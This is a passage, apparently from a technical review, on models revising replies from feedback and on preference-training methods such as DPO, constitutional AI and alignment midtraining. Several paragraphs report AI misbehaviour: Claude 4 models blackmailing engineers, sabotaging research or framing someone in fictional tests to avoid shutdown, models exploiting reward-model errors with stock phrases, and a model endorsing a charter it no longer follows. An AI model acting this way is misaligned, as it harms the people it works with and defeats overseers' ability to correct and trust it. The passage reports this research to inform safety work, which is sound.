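Even the exact list left 10% of the constraints unmet after one revision. Wrong feedback can't explain those failures.

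### Exact feedback for nineteen models

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models that all receive exact feedback. A program checks each draft and reports every remaining violation, and the model revises up to eight times, stopping as soon as a draft passes. The same program determines whether the model has succeeded, so its feedback is always correct and complete.

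The study tested 19 models on 480 cases from each of three families. Exact-length cases require a precise word count and a few given words or phrases. Lexical cases require certain words, often in set positions or at the ends of sentences. Compositional cases require a set number of sentences and either forbid certain words or limit the length of each sentence. The table shows success rates for eight of the models, with the mean taken over the three families.

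| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Mean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3% | 88.1% | 42.9% | 86.7% | 72.6% |
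| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.9% | 9.6% | 35.4% | 69.4% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

With exact feedback, the strongest models now almost always succeed at these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol hit the exact length in only 5.2% of first drafts, but reached it within four revisions 96% of the time. For a model like that, exact feedback makes revision reliable, and the paper's title is too pessimistic.

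Among the other models, size did not predict success well across families. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3 32B by almost 20 points. It also had a slightly higher mean than the 70B Llama, although that comparison is less well controlled because the team ran the larger model through an outside service. Size did help within the Qwen3 series, where mean success rose from 17.4% at 1.7B to 56.0% at 32B. The team turned off Qwen3's option to reason at length before answering, so these scores may understate what the Qwen3 models can do.

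Better first drafts don't explain Llama's lead over the other small models. In 240 exact-length cases, Llama 3.1 8B and another model each revised the same first draft. With Qwen3 14B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 84.6% of cases and Qwen3 14B in 15.8%. With drafts by GLM-4 9B, another small model, Llama succeeded in 85.4% and GLM in 8.3%. Llama led by at least 42 percentage points in all six comparisons, and it did better with the other models' drafts than with its own.

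### Asked to cut twenty words

Suppose a draft has 120 words and the target is 100, so the program tells the model to cut 20. If the model cuts 12, the draft is still 8 words too long, and the next instruction is to cut 8. If the model cuts 30, the draft is 10 words too short, which is wrong but closer to the target. If it cuts 45, the draft is 25 words too short and further from the target than before.

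If a model always makes g times the requested change, the error after each revision is

d′ = (1 − g)d

where d is the current error in words. The error shrinks only if g is between 0 and 2. At g = 0.6, an excess of 20 words becomes 8, then about 3, then about 1, and the fourth revision reaches the target. At g = 2.25 the error grows by a quarter each time and changes sign. At g = 0 the draft stays the same length and the model gets the same report again.

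Real models don't have a constant g. Jiang and Liu's team measured this by keeping a draft fixed and asking models to add or cut 1 to 50 words. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. For Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the median change was zero for every tested request from cutting 10 words to adding 20. Gemma 2 9B's median edits followed the requests fairly closely, yet it succeeded in only 29.6% of exact-length cases.

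The effect of instruction tuning on these responses varied by model. The next table shows how often each model's edit went in the requested direction, increased the error or left the word count unchanged. The columns overlap because an edit can go in the requested direction but overshoot enough to increase the error.

| Model | Right direction | Error increased | Word count unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
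| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 30.7% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90.1% | 21.1% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.1% | 47.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, instruction-tuned | 47.4% | 14.2% | 49.8% |

The tuned Llama usually acted on the request. The tuned Qwen made far fewer harmful edits, but it left the length unchanged half the time.

The base Llama probably registered the feedback. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal state whether the draft was too long or too short 90.1% of the time, about as often as with the tuned version (88.0%). But the base model's edits suggest that it mostly didn't use this information when writing.

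These one-step measurements predict only part of what happens over several rounds. On separate multi-round runs, curves fitted to each model predicted its edits 11% better on average than a single curve for all models. But for six of the nine models, predicting "no change" worked better than using the model's own curve.

The format of the conversation also affects the success rate. The tuned Llama succeeded in 79.0% of exact-length cases with the chat format it was trained on, and in 47.7% with a plain-text format. A developer who sees a model fail to act on feedback should check the format before attributing the failure to the model.

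### Drafts that come back

Models that fail tend to submit the same draft again. They repeated an earlier draft word for word in 85% of failed exact-length runs, 79% of failed lexical runs and 90% of failed compositional runs. About half of the failed exact-length and lexical runs ended with three identical drafts, as did 71% of the failed compositional runs.

Repeated drafts predict a lower chance of success in later revisions. Among exact-length cases still unsolved after four revisions, the odds of success in the last four revisions were about 0.05 times as high when all drafts were repeated as when none were, after adjusting for the remaining error and other differences. If the chance of success were 50% with no repeated drafts, it would be below 5% with all repeated drafts. This doesn't show that repetition causes the failure, since both could happen because the model can't make the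 edit.

More rounds of revision rarely help. When 144 failed runs continued to 32 revisions, only 12 succeeded, 10 of them by Llama 3.1 8B.

A model may repeat its earlier drafts because they are still in the conversation. To test this, the team took repeated drafts by Llama and GLM on exact-length tasks and deleted the earlier dialogue, keeping only the task, the current draft and its feedback. This raised the share of next drafts that were new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. The final success rate rose much less, from 10.8% to 21.7% for Llama and from 3.3% to 8.3% for GLM.

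On the other tasks, deleting the dialogue sometimes made repetition more common. This is partly because, if a model's first revision is identical to its first draft, deleting the history recreates the prompt that led to the repeat. This happened in 209 cases, and the model produced the same text again in 199 of them.

The vitamin shop can stop the loop when a draft repeats, which is easy to detect. Llama revised other models' drafts well, so passing the reply to a better reviser seems more promising than deleting the history. The shop could also send a fixed reply that refers the customer to a pharmacist.

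### Feedback on open-ended tasks

A model that is bad at counting words might still be good at removing a sentence of medical advice. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested revision on 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays as well as mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if another model judges that it satisfies all of them. The table shows pass rates for two models with different amounts of help.

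| Help given | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Fifth answer, no feedback | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| Fifth answer, given the whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Fifth answer, told which items failed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Most of the improvement came from knowing the criteria, and a smaller part from knowing which ones the answer had failed. When told which criteria they had failed, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% and Llama 3.1 8B reached 30.1%. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on half of the criteria, the models fixed those but still struggled with the rest.

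These results may overstate how well the models revise, because the team wrote most of the checklists from reference answers. Telling a model which item it missed can therefore reveal part of the answer. But feedback on a behaviour policy usually does this too. For example, "remove the advice about blood-pressure pills" includes the correction as well as the fault.

Models do worse when feedback explains a mistake without giving the answer. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to ten attempts at maths, science and general-knowledge questions. GPT-4.1 mini, given the correct answer, explained what was wrong with each attempt, and a filter removed the final answer from its feedback. All five models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stopped improving before they reached the accuracy that full use of the feedback would have given.

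Jiang and Zhang's team then had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made on four of the tests, with and without extended reasoning. The classifier attributed 63 to 100% of them to "feedback resistance" and at most 31% to poor feedback. "Resistance" is probably too strong a word, because a model that is told which step of a competition problem is wrong may be unable to do that step correctly. A shop assistant rarely has that problem, since declining a question takes no special skill.

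Even so, a model can receive clear feedback about a refusal and not act on it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that instructs GPT-5.2 to advise on side jobs and decline other topics. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered, then received feedback that it should have declined. Over four revisions, it kept answering the question and changed only the side job it recommended, from live event painting to pet portraits to painting commissions. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

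That case was unusual for its set of tasks. On 30 tasks with complex instructions, seven recent models passed 40 to 67% on the first attempt. When told which requirements they had failed, they passed 93 to 100% within five attempts. Across four sets of tasks, which also covered coding and specialist knowledge, a model annotator judged that 22% of 842 revisions addressed none of the feedback, 34% some and 44% all. Some revisions that addressed all the feedback still failed because they broke a requirement the previous draft had met.

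### From word counts to a behaviour policy

Checking parts of the shop's policy takes judgement, so feedback on those parts will be less accurate than the word counter's, and that limits how well even a perfect reviser can do.

Suppose 95% of first drafts comply, the checker catches a share r of the breaches, and the model eventually fixes a share u of those it hears about. Ignoring false alarms, the share of replies that still breach the policy is

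5% × (1 − ru)

In the tests of company policies described earlier, a model judge with a checklist missed about 30% of errors, so this estimate uses r = 0.7. A model that fixes 99% of reported breaches would then leave about 1.5% of replies in breach, compared with 0.05% if the checker were perfect. A model that fixes only 30% would leave 4.0% with the imperfect checker and 3.5% with the perfect one. A team should therefore work on its checker if its model is strong, but change the model first if it is weak. Twenty-reply conversations need 99.5% adherence, which would require the checker to catch at least 90% of breaches even if the model fixed every breach reported to it.

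Showing a critic model the grading criteria can make its feedback more useful. On the specialist-knowledge tasks in *Seq@K*, models repaired 73.8% of failed requirements when the critic saw the criteria. When it didn't, they repaired 36.8%, about the same as with fresh attempts and no feedback (36.5%). Specific feedback also helps. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), where models translated written requirements into formal logic, accuracy was 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when feedback identified the error than when it said only that the answer was wrong.

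The shop also needs to know whether a revision worked, and asking a judge which version is better is a poor test. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and had models revise them with and without feedback. They then selected the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the error. When Gemini 3 Flash had written both revisions, a stronger Gemini model preferred the corrected one only 54.6% of the time. The same judge did much better when it was shown the needed correction and asked whether the revision had made it, agreeing closely with people (kappa 0.81). The shop should therefore ask the judge whether the new reply still gives advice about the pills, and check separately that it still states the dose.

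Even with accurate feedback, revision corrects only the current reply, and the model may break the same rule in its first draft for the next customer. Training a model to use feedback doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning over several turns taught a model to revise well when it received feedback, but did not improve the first answers it gave without feedback.

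## How does preference training put a policy into the weights?

Preference training is meant to make the model's first draft follow the policy, so that the shop doesn't have to correct the same violation for every customer. It does this by changing π(y|x), the probability that the model gives reply y to message x when the policy isn't in the prompt.

### From comparisons to a reward

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual process before proposing a shortcut. The process begins with supervised fine-tuning on good replies, which produces a reference model, π_ref. This model writes two replies to each of many messages, such as the question about magnesium and blood-pressure pills, and a person marks the better one (y_w) and the worse one (y_l).

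The developer then trains a reward model, r(x, y), which gives each reply a score. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model links the scores to people's choices:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. If two replies have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person chooses either one is 50%. If one reply scores one unit higher, its predicted chance is 73%, and if it scores three units higher, 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

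Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model, π_θ (θ stands for its weights), so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the replies that π_θ writes. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those replies. It measures how far the model has drifted from the reference. A larger β penalises that drift more heavily.

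Without the penalty, the model would maximise its reward by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. Korbak points out that this would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly. Researchers have seen milder versions of this in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where models trained only to maximise a reward became repetitive and less fluent. The penalty also keeps the model close to the kind of text the reward model learned from, where its scores are most accurate.

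### How far one unit of reward goes

The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For each message, the solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model follows the shop's policy in 10% of its replies to mixed questions, and a compliant reply earns one unit more than a breach. The odds of compliance start at 1:9. At β = 0.25, the solution multiplies them by e^4, or about 55, which gives 86% compliance. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000, which gives 99.96%. The result also depends on where the reference model starts:

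| Compliance of the reference model | Solution at β = 0.25 | Solution at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 86% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 36% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 69% |

A reward gap of one unit means that people prefer the compliant reply only 73% of the time, so the trained model can be much more consistent than its labellers. Training also amplifies errors in the reward model, which would hurt the shop. If the reward model wrongly gives one extra unit to replies that answer everything, a model that followed the policy on half of the mixed questions before training would follow it on only 2% of them afterwards, at β = 0.25.

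The table also shows why developers start with supervised fine-tuning. If the reference model almost never declines half a question, the reward has to raise the probability of such replies a lot. The problem is worse in practice than the table suggests, because real training only approximates the solution and learns from replies the model writes. If one reply in 10,000 follows the policy, training may never produce one to reward.

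Korbak argues that this is Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The formula has the same form as the one for examples in a prompt, where each example multiplied the odds by L. If L is 5, one unit of reward shifts the odds as much as about two and a half examples at β = 0.25, and about six at β = 0.1.

Examples help the model infer what kind of document it is in, so adherence can't rise above the rate at which documents of that kind follow the policy. A reward, by contrast, directly raises the odds of compliant replies, so this ceiling doesn't apply.

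### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov's team noticed that the solution can be turned around to express the reward in terms of the trained model:

r(x, y) = β·log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is too expensive to compute, since it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same message, so Z(x) cancels. This leaves a loss, a quantity for training to reduce, that needs no separate reward model:

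L_DPO = −log σ( β·log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β·log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. Before training, π_θ equals π_ref, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If an update doubles the probability of the better reply and halves that of the worse one, then at β = 0.1 the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, and the loss falls to about 0.63.

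Each update pushes the probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down. It gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and almost none to pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting. However, the loss depends only on how likely the chosen reply is relative to the rejected one, so it can fall even when the chosen reply becomes less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability falls further.

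In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than the standard reinforcement-learning method and at least matched it on summaries and single-turn dialogue. Those models are small by today's standards, and none of the tasks involved a behaviour policy.

DPO in this form also learns from a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning scores new replies as the model changes. DPO therefore doesn't correct new kinds of breach that appear during training. Kumar and Zhuang's team had a similar problem when they trained Gemini on old mistakes. The pairs should at least come from the reference model. If they don't, Rafailov's team recommends first fine-tuning that model on the chosen replies to reduce the mismatch between it and the pairs.

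### What a rejected reply adds

Supervised fine-tuning on the good magnesium reply makes the whole reply more likely, including the greeting and the dose, because the example doesn't mark which part mattered. DPO also uses a rejected reply, which might open with the same greeting and dose but then say that magnesium is usually fine with blood-pressure pills. The shared opening cancels out exactly in the DPO update because it adds the same amount to both logarithms. The update therefore comes only from the text that follows, starting where the breach begins.

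Near misses like these are probably the most useful pairs for the shop. If the good reply is also longer and warmer than the bad one, the update will also train the model to write longer, warmer replies.

Askell and colleagues trained models by imitation or on comparisons, then tested how well they could tell better answers from worse ones. Comparisons worked much better on three datasets with a range of quality, such as summaries. They made little difference on six datasets where an answer was simply right or wrong, such as whether code passes its tests. That suggests good examples may be nearly enough for a flat rule like "decline medical questions", while comparisons should help more with mixed questions, where a reply can be partly right. This is only weak evidence about behaviour, because the models weren't writing the replies.

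### Training a model on its own prompted replies

A developer can put the policy in a prompt, collect the model's replies and train on them with the prompt removed, so people don't have to write thousands of replies.

Askell's team introduced an early version called context distillation. If C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the one in training, the loss is

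L(θ) = D_KL(p₀(X|C) ‖ p_θ(X))

Distillation trains a model to predict text without the prompt as the original model did with it. The method might allow prompts too long to fit in the model's context window. On a test of toxic language, the distilled and prompted models did about equally well. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so distillation seems slightly worse than prompting.

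Distillation also copies the prompted model's mistakes. If the shop's prompt produces 80% adherence, a perfect copy will also have 80% adherence. Filtering the replies before training can raise that figure. A judge that catches 70% of breaches and raises no false alarms would remove 14 of the 20 bad replies in every 100, leaving 80 good and 6 bad, or 93% adherence in the training data.

A more recent related method, from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026), uses the user's next message as the prompt. It compares the probability of each token in a reply before and after the model sees that message. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the extra words become less likely once the model has seen the complaint, so training lowers their probability. Training on 14,000 real conversations raised Qwen3-8B's score on an instruction-following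 test from 83.9 to 85.0. Under idealised assumptions, the method maximises the reward of the user in the conversation. That is a bad fit for the vitamin shop's restriction, because customers who wanted medical advice would complain about correct refusals.

### A constitution as the labeller

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used written principles to produce both example replies and preference labels, aiming to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. They began with a model trained with human feedback only to be helpful, and gave it about 183,000 messages designed to draw out harmful replies. The model criticised and revised each reply four times, using one of 16 principles picked at random each time. The team then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful replies.

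In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two replies to each message. Another model, given the pair and a principle, chose reply A or reply B, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" became the preference label. Bai's team mixed these labels with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and finished with reinforcement learning.

People who compared the 52-billion-parameter models judged the one trained only on revisions to be less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than the one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. After the reinforcement-learning stage, the constitutional model was less harmful than all three. The revisions therefore worked mainly as a starting point, which is consistent with how the reference model enters the calculation.

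This method uses self-correction to produce training data instead of using it during the conversation. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and for large models, revising without any critique worked nearly as well. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts. A developer makes the extra model calls once, before release, and can discard bad revisions that a live chatbot would have sent.

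### Teaching the text of the policy

A model trained in this way never sees the constitution during training, only replies and labels that depend on it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) argues that this forces a model to work out the rules from examples, which takes a lot of data and leaves the boundaries blurred. Its method teaches a reasoning model, one that writes out its thinking before replying, what the rules say and how to apply them:

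1. Put the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt and have the model reason about a message and reply.
2. Score the results with a reward model that can also read the policy, and drop the poor ones.
3. Remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on both the reasoning and the reply.
4. Use reinforcement learning, with the same reward model, to improve the reasoning further.

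A shop assistant trained this way might reason that the customer has asked for a dose and for advice about medication, recall that the policy allows only the dose, and then answer. In OpenAI's example, a user sends an encoded message asking how to take payments that the police can't trace. The model decodes the message, recalls the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model resisted harmful requests better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and refused fewer harmless ones. This is a good sign, because a stricter system prompt usually improves resistance to harmful requests while making the model refuse more harmless ones. But o1 differed from those models in many ways, including its ability to reason at length, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the policy training.

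The method depends on a teacher that follows the policy when the policy is in the prompt. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained weaker models on the reasoning of stronger ones and found that larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies. Prompts can also produce preference pairs for narrower policies. *Compliance2LoRA* (2026) describes a way to train a model on only some of a set of rules, which is to collect replies with the full set in the prompt and with only part of it, fine-tune on the partial-set replies, and then apply DPO. *SpecAlign* (2026) has several models interact to generate training data from a written specification.

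### The pipelines of 2026

Recent pipelines train the model on documents about the policy before training it on example replies. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic changed its training after Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic now trains on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, then on rewritten replies, then with reinforcement learning in varied settings.

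The effect of training depended heavily on how the team produced the replies. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well in similar situations lowered this only to 15%. The team then generated the transcripts with an extra system prompt about honesty, openness and respect for rules, and removed that prompt before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it gave its reasons more often in the second.

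A dataset of advice to users facing ethical dilemmas worked as well with about a tenth of the text, even though it looked much less like the tests. In the last step of making it, Claude reread each reply beside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a separate experiment, and the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

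In all these pipelines, prompting is a stage of training, so a developer choosing between a prompt and training may need a good prompt either way. But a prompt for generating data is easier to get right, because it has to work on only one model, the developer can discard bad outputs, and its length no longer matters once training is over.

### Learning the labellers' tastes

A common objection to preference training is that people's choices reflect more than the policy. Labellers may also favour long or flattering replies, and training can amplify a slight preference. Suppose labellers prefer a reply with a gushing opening 55% of the time, all else being equal. That corresponds to 0.2 units of extra reward. If half of the reference model's replies have such an opening, the solution at β = 0.25 produces one 69% of the time, and at β = 0.1, 88% of the time. The shop wants a low β for compliance,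 but lowering β makes this side effect worse.

Bai's team had seen something similar with refusals in earlier work, when they asked labellers simply to choose the more harmless reply and the labellers rewarded evasion. The resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions, and after one objectionable message it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. A developer who asks labellers to pick the "safer" reply should expect the same problem.

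The obvious remedy is to give labellers the actual policy, including which requests the assistant must answer. In the constitutional work, the principles and the new instructions to human testers favoured replies that engaged with the question, and the trained model was almost never evasive. Developers can also match the two replies in each pair for length and tone. Using a model as the labeller doesn't remove the problem, because emotional tone still biases even recent model judges. Kutasov's team found that filtering transcripts with their usual reward model worked worse than filtering with a prompted judge, probably because the reward model was a poor measure of good behaviour in those situations.

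### Too much of a good reward

Even a fairly accurate reward model makes errors, and a language model trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit them. Bai and colleagues saw this when they overtrained their constitutional models. The models responded harshly to users, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative messages. Presumably the reward model scored such phrases highly wherever they appeared.

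KL penalties limit this, but the team found other measures that helped. They rewrote some principles to discourage preachy replies and drew one of the 16 principles at random for each label. When the labelling model reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were usually close to 0% or 100%, so the team clamped them to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 units and a 60% label to a gap of only 0.4. Lowering a pair's label from 99% to 60% therefore has much the same effect on that pair as making β eleven times larger.

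These judgements of quality were informal, and the models date from 2022. The lesson for developers is still to check adherence throughout training, using separate messages and a different judge. If the reward keeps rising but adherence measured this way stops improving, further training is more likely to teach the model habits than to improve its compliance.

### Rules that the examples leave out

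The hardest objection to answer is that training examples can't cover every message, so a model may learn a simpler rule that fits all the examples but fails in rare cases. Kutasov's team concluded that this had caused much of Claude 4's misbehaviour. Nearly all its safety training consisted of ordinary chats, and the good behaviour didn't carry over to tasks where the model used tools and acted on its own. Training on scenarios close to the blackmail test it had failed could bring the blackmail rate near zero, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but that model still misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training.

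In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether midtraining on documents about a policy can fill such gaps. Midtraining is extra training between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. On new cases where the approaches gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

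The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, and adherence fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter about as well as before, so asking it about its rules would not have revealed the change.

This result is less surprising given that only those 164 examples showed which approach to take when the two conflicted. If most of the shop's training messages are simple, a few badly labelled mixed questions could likewise determine how the assistant treats all mixed questions.

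Baines's team also fine-tuned models on five of the charter's rules and relied on the documents alone to teach the other two. The models learned the five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version not trained on documents about the charter, and Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. The benefit was even smaller when the documents described the two rules but contained no examples of an AI following them. Training on documents about a policy is therefore far from enough to make a model follow it reliably, at least with this recipe.

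OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, also reports discouraging results. OpenAI trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on 230,000 fictional documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. The two copies answered differently on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but the difference mostly disappeared in realistic chats. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, neither copy differed clearly from a model trained without such documents.

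These findings conflict less with Anthropic's than they seem to. OpenAI's documents were stories about AIs in general, not explanations of the model's own policy, and the researchers deliberately left out safety training afterwards. Anthropic combined its documents with demonstrations and reinforcement learning, and Kutasov and colleagues also say that demonstrations and principles work best together. Baines and colleagues found that documents help when later training covers all the rules, and they acknowledge that companies' private methods may work better than theirs.

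Broader training seems to help. Kutasov's team added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing chat exercises, and results on the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded traits that benefit people in realistic scenarios. They found improvements on dozens of tests, including some in areas the training didn't cover.

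Another approach is to train the model to do what it says it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) ask a model to state its rule for a type of request, then separately give it a request of that type. A panel of model judges scores whether the reply follows the stated rule, and reinforcement learning rewards replies that do. The failure rate on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, fell from 15.0% to 0.5% without many more refusals of harmless requests. This training addresses the problem seen in the charter experiment, where the model endorsed one rule and followed another. For the shop to use it, the model's stated rule would have to match the shop's policy, and the judges would have to recognise a breach in a mixed reply, the task on which model judges have been weakest.

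## Is the same feedback better spent on text or on weights?

A team that has a reward model can use its scores to train the language model, to improve each reply before sending it, or to search once for a better prompt. A fair comparison of these options must use the same starting model and the same source of feedback.

### Revising one reply at a time

Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, came close to such a comparison. Their method, TPO, leaves the model's weights alone and works on one message at a time:

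1. Sample five replies and score each with the reward model.
2. Show the model the best and worst replies, and ask it why the best one is better.
3. Have the model turn this critique into instructions for improvement.
4. Have it write five new replies that follow the instructions, and score those too.
5. Repeat from step 2, then send the highest-scoring reply from any round.

With two rounds of revision, as in their main tests, the model writes 15 candidates for every reply it sends.

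For the question about magnesium and blood-pressure pills, the best candidate might give the dose and decline to answer the rest, while the worst adds that the pills are fine to take with it. Ideally, the language model would identify the medical advice as the problem and write new replies without it. But the reward model supplies only scores, so the language model has to infer the reasons for them and might attribute the best reply's score to its friendlier tone.

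Li's team call the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", terms from an earlier framework, TextGrad. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how a small change to each weight would change the loss, so a small enough step in the right direction will reduce it. Written advice offers no such guarantee. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found that prompt-search methods based on this analogy often improve performance, but the analogy doesn't accurately explain how they behave. TPO keeps every candidate, so a bad round of revision can't lower the score of the reply it finally sends.

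### One reward model, two uses

Li and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. For the DPO version, they sampled five replies to each training message, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs. For TPO, they used the same reward model while the language model answered the test questions. The table also shows Meta's own Instruct version, with and without TPO.

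| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | XSTest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.1 | 16.8 | 27.8 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| Starting model with DPO | 50.4 | 23.1 | 32.3 | 89.8 | 63.4 |
| Starting model with TPO | 69.7 | 40.5 | 33.0 | 90.4 | 71.2 |
| Instruct version | 59.0 | 34.9 | 36.9 | 88.7 | 66.4 |
| Instruct version with TPO | 69.5 | 48.5 | 39.1 | 89.6 | 71.6 |

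Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 measure how often a model judge prefers a model's replies over those of an older GPT-4 model. TPO leads DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 17.4 points in raw win rate but only 0.7 points after correcting for length, so most of the lead seems to come from longer replies. The Arena-Hard result is a raw win rate, so length probably inflates it too. In one example from the paper, about where to study robotics, the critique praised the best reply for listing five universities when the worst named only one. Feedback like that will tend to make replies longer.

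The gain in mathematics is more convincing because those answers are either right or wrong. XSTest comes closest to testing a behaviour policy, since it checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests and answers harmless ones that sound unsafe. TPO beat DPO by only 0.6 points on that test.

Li's team also report gains on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, two sets of prompts about helpfulness and safety, but the scores on both come from the reward model that TPO was optimising. Choosing the best of 15 candidates by that score would raise it even if the replies were no better. HH-RLHF scores also rose when TPO optimised a different reward model, which is some evidence of a real improvement, but both reward models might give longer replies higher scores. The finding that TPO made repeated replies more consistent than DPO did has the same problem, since consistency here means less variation in the reward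 score.

The comparison is also unequal in computation, because the DPO model wrote one reply and TPO chose from 15. A fairer comparison would use the highest-scoring of 15 replies from the DPO model. Revision does improve on selection alone, since GPT-4 preferred TPO's replies to the best of 60 unrevised replies 57.5% of the time. A developer can also combine TPO with preference training. TPO improved the Instruct version, which had already had preference training, and this combination had the highest AlpacaEval 2 scores in the table.

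### Newer models and smaller ones

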